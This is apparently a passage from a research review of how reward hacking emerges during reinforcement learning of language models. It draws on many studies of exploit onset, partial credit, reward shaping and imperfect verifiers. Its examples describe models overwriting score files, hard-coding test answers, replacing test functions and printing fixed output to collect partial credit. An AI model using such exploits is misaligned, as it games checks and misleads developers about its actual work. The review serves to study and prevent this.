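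The main limitation is that the researchers had to raise the propensities artificially. Even if a judge had accepted every exploit the original model produced, the model would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step from them, about 70 times less than from any exploit that took off. Extending the fitted line to that level predicts that exploitation would begin after more than 10,000 steps, and these runs lasted 300. The unseeded runs showed no exploitation, as the account predicts, but the experiment cannot show which exploit an unseeded model would eventually find.

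Seeding was also heavy in the main runs, where exploits replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, though the two-exploit runs needed only 3% to 3.8%. Exploitation was more common at higher doses. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, none of 112 combinations of run and exploit reached onset at the lowest dose, compared with two at the middle dose and seven at the highest. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). All the evidence comes from one small model and 14 known exploits, and a larger model might find others.

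Low natural propensities to exploit have also caused problems for other researchers. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that Qwen models learned to exploit coding tasks very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

### The same exploit under different training recipes

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied exploits that models produced without seeding. They did 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 recipes, which are combinations of starting model, prompt selection and order, number of rollouts, learning rate and other settings.

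In most runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but did not show it. A policy could therefore write its own version and earn full reward if its program passed. In the remaining runs, the policy could earn full reward by hard-coding the examples from the problem statement. The researchers defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated.

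Some policies that cheated more often at the start had a later onset, taking substantially longer to reach 50%. The training recipe also changed the timing for a given starting policy. More rollouts per prompt led to earlier onset, as one would expect if each step then contains more rewarded exploits. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the difficult problems are then grouped at the end, where correct solutions are rare and compete only weakly with cheating.

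They then built a simulator that could predict onset without running the full training. For every prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, an exploit and anything else. It repeatedly samples simulated rollouts and updates these probabilities with a rule learned from real runs, including how a result on one prompt affects the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight recipes for the larger one. Its estimate of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. When they used five real runs of a recipe to estimate the median of five others, the error was 23.5%, so onset varies a good deal by chance.

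The simulator also helped identify safer recipes. Four prompt orders selected with it reached onset 96.6% later on average than four ordinary ones.

These findings are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues rank exploits within a single run, where the problems, learning rate and competition from honest answers are the same for every exploit, while Deng and colleagues compare runs in which those conditions differ. A high initial propensity can therefore put an exploit ahead of others in its own run without making it spread sooner than an exploit in another run. The simulator still uses propensity, in the form of each prompt's initial rate of cheating, but it treats all exploits as one category, so it cannot predict which loophole a policy will use.

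The hard-coding runs are evidence against exposure as a complete explanation. Among programs that passed only the visible examples, honest but faulty attempts were relatively common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. Counting rewarded programs at the start would have wrongly predicted that the faulty attempts would win out. A likely reason is carry-over between similar outputs, since storing the visible answers is the same trick on every problem, while a faulty algorithm is usually specific to one. In the simulator, the three prompts whose exploits most encouraged cheating elsewhere all involved hard-coding or similar shortcuts.

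Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically why an exploit's current frequency does not settle whether it will grow. Let h be the share of accepted responses that are exploits. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions of parameter change that most increase the log-probability of exploits, correct responses and rejected responses respectively. Under exact gradient updates and a checker that accepts every correct response, h grows if and only if

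(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it increases with h if the directions stay the same. So an exploit that already makes up much of the accepted work tends to gain more. The first term doesn't contain h. It is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct responses. It can also be negative enough to make a common exploit less common, so cheating can increase in one policy and decrease in another that initially cheats just as often.

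Experiments with deliberately biased judges fit this idea. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a judge award a bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time, such as particular words, blessings or self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did in the other two, possibly because the feature was too rare.

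Onset came earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. Self-praise was more common in poor answers than in good ones, and its onset came after step 450 on both datasets. Features that were about equally common in good and poor answers reached onset by step 116. This evidence is modest because there were only six onsets. The measurements were also made during training, so they help explain the timing but are not a forecast.

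### A planted word

The results of Lyu and colleagues suggest that an exploit ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to appear. A small experiment in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from the hosted AI training company Prime Intellect, found a much weaker effect. The researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one word. They did a separate training run for each of six words, with 100 steps and a batch size of 128.

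The table's last column shows how long each word would have taken if time were inversely proportional to its frequency, using "forgotten" as the starting point.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it | Steps predicted from "forgotten" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 550 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 275 |
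| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 183 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 55 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | not applicable |

"Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only about four times as long. Prime Intellect found that, above a frequency of about 1%, halving the frequency added only three to five steps. Exponential growth produces this pattern because a word whose share doubles every few steps needs only one more doubling if it starts at half the frequency. In the take-off formula, by contrast, a rare exploit also grows by a smaller percentage at each step.

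Group comparisons may explain part of the disagreement. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) derives how strongly GRPO pushes, on average, towards a rewarded response. For a fairly rare response, the push is roughly proportional to the average of √(M(K − M)), where K is the group size and M is the number of rewarded responses in the group. If groups are large enough to contain several copies of the exploit, this average grows only with the square root of the exploit's frequency, so an exploit 25 times rarer would take about five times as long. If most groups contain no copy, the average is proportional to the frequency, and the rarer exploit would take 25 times as long. Lyu and colleagues used groups of eight and exploits with propensities of a few percent at most, so most of their groups contained no copy of any given exploit.

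The one-over-frequency rule therefore applies again to very rare exploits. For a model with only two possible responses, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* proves that GRPO needs on average at least 1/(bp) visits to a prompt, where b is the number of responses per visit and p is the starting probability of the rewarded response. With eight responses per visit and a starting probability of one in a million, that is an average of at least 125,000 visits.

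Results for the rarest words in the planted-word test hint at the same change. "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" and took more than twice as long. But all six frequencies are whole multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story out of 640. In that case, its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%.

The words also differed in how well they suited the story. When "Tuesday" was the rewarded word, the model began writing a different type of story, and the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. Rewarding "copper" changed other words very little, since a copper key fits easily into a forest story. Because of these differences, results from six words are a weak basis for a general law.

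### When easy tasks help an exploit

Prime Intellect's researchers also tested how the difficulty of the visible task affects exploitation. They asked a model for short texts that met formatting rules and secretly added a reward for the word "silver". When the visible score required meeting every rule at once, which the model almost never managed, it took 38 steps until half of the texts contained "silver". It took 47 or 51 steps when the visible task was so easy that the model had the maximum score from the start, and 58 or 77 steps when the model could gradually improve its visible score.

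When the letter "v" was banned, using "silver" broke a visible rule, but the model adopted the word even more readily. The ban made a good visible score harder to reach, so earning the hidden reward became the easiest way to improve.

Very easy tasks thus helped training find the exploit here, although easy problems prevented exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because a model can add "silver" to a perfect text, whereas a lone brace replaces the answer to a mathematics problem. When every text earns full marks for the visible task, only the hidden word makes their rewards differ, so it receives all the advantage. A brace can at best match the reward of the other mathematics answers if they are all correct.

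Difficulty may also change how often a model attempts an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, without further training, on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. Most models cheated more often at higher difficulty levels in most of the games. Training may therefore be more likely to find an exploit on a hard task, because the policy tries it more often and each success has a larger effect on training.

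### How remote an exploit can be

Prime Intellect's experiment is too limited to establish its conclusion that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify. Even at its starting frequency, the rarest word would have appeared about 20 times in the run's 12,800 rollouts, so every word was common enough to be sampled.

The disagreement with Lyu and colleagues matters most for large runs. According to their fitted line, an exploit takes off after about the number of steps needed to earn 280 rewards at its starting rate. For Prime Intellect's four rarest words, the figure is about 20 to 40 rewards. This may be partly because Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher, so each reward could change the policy more.

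Suppose a training run draws ten million rollouts. If an exploit needs 280 rewards, its exposure must be at least one in 36,000. If it needs only 20, one in 500,000 is enough. These limits differ by a factor of 14, which is small compared with the differences in propensity between exploits that nobody has seeded. The three-step tampering with the score file, at one in a million, would appear about ten times, which is too few in either case. In a run ten times as large, it would appear about 100 times, which is enough by Prime Intellect's figures but not by those of Lyu and colleagues. This arithmetic assumes that other updates neither suppress the exploit between appearances nor encourage it through carry-over.

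Applying such a limit requires measuring propensities far too small to estimate by ordinary sampling. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to estimate them indirectly. The researchers started a model's reasoning with text that made an exploit more likely, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. They tested the method on a 20-billion-parameter model as they fine-tuned it on exploits, without reinforcement learning. At the first checkpoint, the method gave an estimated exploit rate of three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in 10,000.

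The method failed because it looked for deliberate cheating. At an early checkpoint, 35 of 56 observed exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model mostly reasoned normally and happened to write code that exploited the checker, so openings about cheating missed the most likely route to an exploit. The trend in the estimates was more useful, and it separated the kinds of exploit that later became common from those that did not. But this was an easy test, because it mainly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

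## How partial credit makes a distant exploit reachable

To tamper with the score file, the policy must find it, work out its format, and overwrite it after the script has finished. If the policy does each of these in 1% of rollouts, and the three are independent, it does all three in only one rollout in a million. Until that happens, the policy earns no reward from tampering, so training can't reinforce it.

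### Learning the moves one at a time

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, an exploit quickly became more frequent after earning roughly 280 rewards. At 256 rollouts per step, the complete three-move exploit would need about 1.1 million steps to earn that many.

Suppose instead that each move earns a small reward. The policy makes the first move in about 2.6 of the 256 rollouts in a step, so that move earns 280 rewards within about 110 steps. Soon afterwards, nearly every rollout contains it, and 1% of them go on to the second move. The second move starts to spread after about another 110 steps, and the third about 110 steps after that. Learning the whole exploit now takes about 330 steps, plus the time each move takes to spread. If the moves can earn their rewards in any order, training can strengthen all three at once, in about 110 steps.

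More generally, an exploit of n moves, each with probability p, first appears after about 1/pⁿ rollouts. If training can learn the moves one at a time, the policy needs only about 1/p rollouts to find each new move, or n/p for all of them. At 1% per move, a three-move exploit takes about a million rollouts to find all at once and about 300 to find move by move. For five moves, the numbers are ten billion and 500.

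The intermediate rewards can be small because, when only one sample in a group earns a reward, standard GRPO gives it the same advantage whether that reward is 0.1 or 1.0.

### Where independence fails

If each move occurs in 1% of rollouts, the complete exploit could occur in anywhere from 0% to 1% of them. It reaches 1% if the same rollouts contain all three moves, perhaps because the policy occasionally looks for a way around the tests and follows through. Suppose the policy finds the score file in 1% of rollouts, works out the format in 30% of those, and then overwrites the file in half of those. The exploit then occurs in one rollout in 667, or about 115 times in a run of 76,800 rollouts, and training might find it without partial credit.

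One move can also make a later one less likely. The first can reduce the chance of the third, for example, because a rollout that spends most of its allowed length inspecting the folder may end before the script has finished. To find out how remote an exploit is, researchers should therefore measure how often the policy makes each move after it has made the earlier ones, and multiply those frequencies.

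These figures change during training. Strengthening the first move may partly carry over to the second, as learning to switch tools at one obstacle did in the puzzle games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. But training can also make the policy's behaviour less varied, and so make the second move rarer than it was at the start.

### Three effects of the same score

In the working-days folder, partial credit can lead towards a program that stores all ten answers, since each stored answer can raise the score.

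Collecting partial credit can also be the whole exploit. If two of the ten pairs have the answer 5, a program that always prints 5 scores 0.2 without reading the dates.

Partial credit can also lead towards an honest program. Fixing a leap-year mistake might raise the score from 0.7 to 0.8, which strengthens honest programming and reduces how much an exploit could add to the score. The scoring rule is the same in all three cases, and a judge who awards points for separate rubric items gives partial credit in the same way. The effect of partial credit depends on which programs the policy writes and which of them score above the group's average.

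### Digital organisms with and without intermediate rewards

Simulated evolution provides some of the clearest evidence that intermediate rewards determine what a search reaches. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied populations of 3,600 small programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. Programs that could perform certain logic functions on 32-bit strings received extra processing time, so they made more copies of themselves.

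The hardest of the nine functions was EQU, which compares two strings and writes 1 wherever they agree and 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was NAND, and EQU takes at least five NAND operations. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Every population began with identical copies of an ancestor that could only copy itself, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest function. Each of the simplest functions doubled the rate at which a program received processing time, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

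| Functions that earned processing time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed to find EQU even though they tried more programs, about 21.5 million different ones on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned processing time. Neither group could have found EQU by trying programs at random, because there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length.

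When simpler functions also earned rewards, EQU was usually close to a program the population already contained. In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation. In one population that the researchers examined in detail, EQU depended on 35 instructions, and simpler functions also depended on 22 of them.

The middle row suggests that removing one intermediate reward may not block an exploit. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the simpler functions, with ten populations for each, and at least one population evolved EQU every time. There were many routes to EQU, so some remained even without those functions.

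In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a mutation that was harmful when it appeared one step earlier. One such mutation disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU. A population can keep a less fit variant alive long enough for a later mutation to build on it. GRPO trains a single policy and makes below-average rollouts less likely, so it may be worse at finding solutions that first require a drop in reward.

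The experiment's design also helped EQU evolve, since the rewarded functions were natural building blocks for it. Lenski and colleagues answer that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. For reward hacking, however, the experiment doesn't show how often a real reward happens to give credit for the building blocks of an exploit.

### A puzzle that a language model had never solved

Intermediate rewards can have the same effect on a language model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of programming problems called DELTA. Some of them come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory to sort robots by the strips of coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for describing these factories, so that no model could have seen it in its training data. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory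 must accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the HAS test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The researchers then trained it in three ways:

- With a reward only for passing every test, training stagnated.
- With a reward for the share of tests passed, the score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
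- With the share of tests as a warm-up, followed by a reward only for passing every test, the model passed all the tests in under 1% of attempts for about 450 steps. Its success rate then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

Partial credit was not enough by itself, but it only had to make complete solutions common enough for the strict reward to start reinforcing them. At 768 rollouts per step, a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a complete solution about every 13 steps.

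The HAS solutions were honest, but the mechanism doesn't depend on honesty, so an exploit that passes every test could become learnable in the same way. A model trained first with partial credit and later with a strict check might also keep an exploit that it would never have found under the strict check alone.

A warm-up on partial credit does not always work. In PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, but the model never passed every test. The partial credit apparently made the model more likely to write programs that were no closer to a solution.

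Sun and colleagues also tried using easier puzzles as the intermediate steps. They trained the model on some basic puzzles, then on one of two puzzle families of similar difficulty, and then on HAS. One family asked for factories that match colour patterns, and after training on it the model mastered HAS almost completely. The other asked for factories that read the colours as binary digits and compare the result with a number, and after training on it the model's success rate on HAS stayed low. A useful intermediate step therefore has to exercise a skill that the final behaviour needs.

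### Dense rewards that stayed at zero

A reward is dense if it arrives often during a task or distinguishes many degrees of success, and sparse if it depends only on final success or failure. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a task on which dense rewards did not help. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and must give the path from the centre to a particular end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded before training, and its success rate stayed at zero after ordinary training on the final answer.

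The researchers then tried two methods that reward intermediate steps of reasoning. The first, VinePPO, rewards a step by how much it raises the model's chance of success. To estimate this, it has the model finish the task several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then compares the success rates. But the model failed every time from both points, so the reward was always zero. VinePPO can reward intermediate steps only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

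The second method makes the same comparison but has a different model finish the task. Prakash and Buvanesh used two helper models that could solve about 65% and 85% of the graphs. About half of the steps earned a nonzero reward with one helper, and about 60% with the other. The trained model still never solved the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the helpers were too different from the trained model. Some steps may be useful only to a model that can search a graph.

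Adding easier graphs to the training data worked without any change to the reward or training method. When half of the graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones. Adding other easy graphs did not work. With two branches of five nodes, the model often explored only two branches before answering, even on large graphs. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to go back from a dead end. Mixing all the sizes also worked, so the researchers recommend this to anyone who can't tell in advance which examples will help.

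These results contradict DELTA less than they seem to. A test script rewards each test a program passes, even if no program has ever passed them all. VinePPO's rewards for intermediate steps depend on final success, so they are missing when a model has yet to succeed, which is when it needs them. None of the methods on the graph task directly rewarded the correct part of an incomplete path, which would have been the closest equivalent to scoring each test.

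The easier graphs suggest that the intermediate steps to an exploit can be in other tasks. Suppose some training folders keep the score in a clearly labelled text file that the model can overwrite with one command. The model could learn to tamper there and then try the same thing in the working-days folder, where the first two moves earn no reward. A developer who examined only the working-days folder would conclude that training would not find the exploit.

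### Sharing credit across a chain of actions

Partial credit can also help when an agent must carry out a chain of actions. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared dense and sparse rewards for an agent that handles customers' requests at a simulated shop by looking up records and changing a database. For each comparison, they collected one batch of rollouts, scored it in different ways, and made a single round of updates with each set of scores, so any difference came from the scoring, not the data.

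Training with a sparse reward for complete success lowered the agent's average score on held-out tasks from 0.522 to 0.484, while a dense reward for progress on the database fields raised it to 0.563. A coarse version of the dense reward, with three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), did almost as well. The researchers conclude that the fine gradations hardly mattered and that the benefit came from groups in which every rollout failed. The sparse reward gives the model nothing to learn from in such a group, but the dense reward scores some failures higher than others.

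The held-out score also depended on how the training software divided this credit among the turns of a rollout. A successful rollout needed five to eight actions, but in 98% of rollouts, all the measurable progress came from the single turn when the agent wrote to the database. Looking up a customer's order, for example, changes nothing in the database, but the agent can't exchange an item without doing it. Giving all the credit to the turns that made progress lowered the held-out score by 0.053 compared with giving every turn the same advantage. Giving it to random turns lowered the score by about as much.

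The first two steps in tampering with the score file are similar, because neither changes the score. Standard GRPO gives every part of a rollout the same advantage, so one successful overwrite also reinforces the earlier search for the file. However, the experiment covers only the first round of updates with five seeds, so it can't show where a long run would end.

### Credit worth collecting for its own sake

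Partial credit can stall training if the policy can collect it without making progress. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Agnostics* when they trained Qwen3 4B to solve competitive programming problems in Lua, one of the less common programming languages they studied. A correct program earned a reward of 1, and a program that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer earned 0.2.

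The average reward from such wrong answers rose faster than the reward from correct ones. The model often described its answer as a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only the string "0". A model can reach this exploit without any intermediate steps, because any model that can write a program can write one that ignores the problem.

A short calculation shows why it pays. Suppose an honest program is correct with probability s and fails to run with probability e. Its expected reward is

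s + 0.2(1 − s − e)

while a program that prints "0" always earns 0.2. The honest program earns more on average only if s is greater than e/4. If 40% of the model's honest programs crash, it has to solve more than 10% of the problems to do better than printing "0". On a problem that it never solves, printing "0" is at least as good as any attempt.

On 105 held-out problems from the same source, two models trained with partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6%, while a model trained without it solved 24.8%. On a second benchmark, the scores were 18.6% and 20.2% with partial credit and 23.0% without. This smaller gap is weak evidence, because other runs without partial credit and with the same main settings scored as low as 19.9%. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the problem statement, but models learned to hard-code those tests, and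 the final setup gave no partial credit.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem long before language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. It was unlikely to reach the goal by chance, so they also rewarded it for moving towards the goal, but did not penalise it for moving away. The bicycle learned to ride in a loop, earning reward on the part of each lap that brought it nearer to the goal.

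Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are free of such side effects. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. The potential might be higher for states closer to the goal. When an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

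F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. The bicycle gains when it approaches the goal and loses the same amount when it rides away, so a full lap earns nothing.

The same cancellation works for any rollout. If an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

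γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state always has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent began. Shaping therefore changes the score of every policy by the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless one knows more about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, apart from rescaling the original reward.

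A model keeps ordinary partial credit when it stops, but loses credit from potential-based shaping. Suppose a model in the working-days folder improves its program until it passes four of the ten tests, then seven, and then stops. If the potential is the share of tests passed and γ = 1, the model receives 0.4, then 0.3, and loses 0.7 when it stops, for a total of zero. With ordinary partial credit, it would keep the 0.7 for its unfinished program.

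### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem identifies which policies are optimal, but not which ones training reaches, and the Lua experiment shows that these can differ. Solving every problem would have earned a reward of 1 each time, five times as much as printing "0", so partial credit had not changed which policy was best. Training still moved the model towards printing the fixed string, because it could already do that and could not yet solve most of the problems.

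The theorem also applies to exploits. If overwriting the score file is the best policy under the original reward, it is still the best policy after shaping. A developer might encourage exploration by adding a potential that rises when the agent opens unfamiliar files, and this could make the exploit much easier to reach.

Not every training method can use the extra rewards. GRPO usually gives each rollout one total reward. Under potential-based shaping with γ = 1, the extra rewards add up to the same constant for every rollout in a group, since all start from the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes that constant, so the shaping has no effect. This shaping can help only methods that assign credit to each step separately.

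### How a middling reward can hold training in place

Shang and colleagues point out that the theory of reward shaping mostly leaves out how training by small updates behaves. Their Theorem 1 concerns a policy with three kinds of output. One output earns the highest reward, another earns a mediocre reward that is still above the policy's starting average, and all the others earn less than that average. The outputs' feature vectors are perpendicular, so what the policy learns about one output doesn't carry over to another.

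The theorem compares two training runs, one in which the mediocre output earns its true reward and one in which it earns the lowest possible reward. If the best output is rare enough at the start, the first run takes longer to reach nearly the highest reward, and making the best output rarer can make the difference in training time arbitrarily large.

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.001, while the mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 0.1. All other outputs have a reward of −1.

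1. The average reward is −0.818, so the advantages are 1.818 for the best output and 1.618 for the mediocre one.
2. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives the rates at which the logits rise, about 0.0018 for the best output and 0.16 for the mediocre one, a difference of a factor of 89.
3. If the remaining probability is spread over many bad outputs, the best output loses probability at first, even though it scores far above average.
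4. The policy eventually produces the mediocre output almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the mediocre output gains little from further updates, and the best output is so rare that it gains little too.

In the second run, the policy never shifts toward the mediocre output, so the best output's probability starts rising immediately. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best output starts with probability p, the first run takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), and the second at most on the order of 1/p. The ratio of these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks. Ignoring unknown constants, it is only about 3 when p is one in a million. The proof therefore guarantees a large absolute difference in time, but not that the first run takes many times as long.

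Carry-over determines whether the mediocre output hinders training from reaching the best output or helps it get there. If the two outputs have similar features, the mediocre one need not be an obstacle. If their feature vectors point in opposing directions, the delay is even longer, and training may never reach the best output. Learning to write a program with one stored answer probably helps training reach a program with ten, whereas a program that prints "0" has little in common with one that solves the problem.

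Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two formatting instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and nothing otherwise. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the model initially followed the two about equally often, either reward usually worked. The exceptions included cases where partial credit taught both instructions quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

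The same trap can keep training away from an exploit. If most programs in the working-days folder already score 0.8 legitimately, they may crowd out a rare exploit that would have scored 1.0.

### Honest progress as competition

Even without such a trap, credit for honest work reduces an exploit's advantage. Suppose a group contains seven honest but faulty programs and one that replaces the test function. If only a perfect score counts, the seven score 0 and the exploit's advantage is about 2.5. Suppose instead that the reward is the share of tests passed, and the honest programs score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The exploit still scores 1.0, but its advantage is only about 1.6. The best honest program has an advantage of about 1.0, so the update that strengthens the exploit also strengthens a nearly correct solution.

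This protection depends on the honest scores being spread out. If all seven honest programs stop at 0.9 because of the same mistake, the exploit's advantage returns to 2.5, even though it scores only 0.1 higher. Partial credit therefore reduces an exploit's advantage most while the model is still improving honestly, and much less once it is stuck.

Partial credit may have little effect in practice on when exploitation begins. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that exploitation began slightly later when the reward was proportional to the number of tests passed, but the difference was not statistically significant.

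## How usable but incomplete checks reward steps toward an exploit

A score leads a policy towards an exploit only if steps towards the exploit raise the score every time the policy takes them. Suppose the developers of the working-days task could score a program with a complete check that covers every possible pair of dates and that the model can't alter, with a coin toss, or with their existing script, which tests ten pairs.

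The complete check leaves no loophole because a program can raise its score only by giving right answers for more dates, so a program with ten stored answers scores close to zero.

The coin toss gives every program an average reward of 0.5. A program with stored answers might score above the group's average in one step and below it in the next, so the updates tend to cancel out.

Under the ten-pair script, the average reward for an output y is

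R(y) = G(y) + B(y)

where G(y) is the reward the output deserves and B(y) is the check's error. Honest fixes raise G and stored answers raise B, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. Because the script makes the same error every time it runs the same program, storing answers brings dependable gains.

Few real checks are complete. Even Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can't check whether the formal statement expresses the problem the developers had in mind, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

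### Random errors and consistent ones

A check can also make its errors at random. Suppose it accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, regardless of anything else about them. Right answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong answers earn a, a difference of

J = 1 − a − b

A complete check has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. When J is between 0 and 1, right answers still earn more than wrong ones, and no kind of wrong answer earns more than any other. In theory, the check's errors then only slow learning down.

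Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract long decimals, a task with exact answers, and deliberately introduced different kinds of errors into the check. The table gives the percentage of new problems the models answered correctly.

| Check used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
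| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Complete check | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Also accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Also accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Also accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Also accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did far less damage than consistently accepting wrong answers that contained a particular word. The words "Certainly!" and "python" had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A model can write "Certainly!" and then solve the problem as before. But once every response begins that way, they all earn the reward, so training no longer favours correct arithmetic and progress stops. With "python", the models began to write pretend code followed by an invented result.

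A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training. Its training went much as it would have under a complete check, even though the loophole was open throughout.

### Random rewards that seemed to help

Some results appear to contradict the claim that models learn nothing from a random signal. Gupta and Joshi report that the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark after training with random rewards, and by 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

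One proposed cause is clipping, a rule that limits how much an update can change the probability of each token. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the idea that clipping favours behaviour that is already likely. With a 20% limit, a token with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities stop at 1. Random updates might therefore make common behaviour slightly more common.

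Another possibility is that the model had seen the benchmark before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces the gains to memorised answers and finds no meaningful improvement on a separate set of calculation problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calls the findings conflicting. Other researchers consider the clipping effect too small to matter.

On either explanation, random rewards bring out what the model already tends to do. Neither mechanism would help a policy reach a rare exploit, and the clipping effect would tend to make rare behaviour rarer.

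### Unit tests

A unit test checks one input, so code can pass a set of tests and still fail on other inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. They also describe a logic benchmark in which a model should find the rule behind a set of labelled examples, but the check covers only the labels. After reinforcement learning, one model listed the labels instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

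But weak tests don't always lead a policy to an exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in half of the runs and from a larger set of about 105 per task in the other half.

The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time. Some programs passed these tests but failed the larger set. Audits found that nearly half of those programs were wrong, while the rest had failed because of problems with the tests. Yet such programs did not become more common over 400 steps, or when training continued to 800. On new tasks, the models trained with few tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the others.

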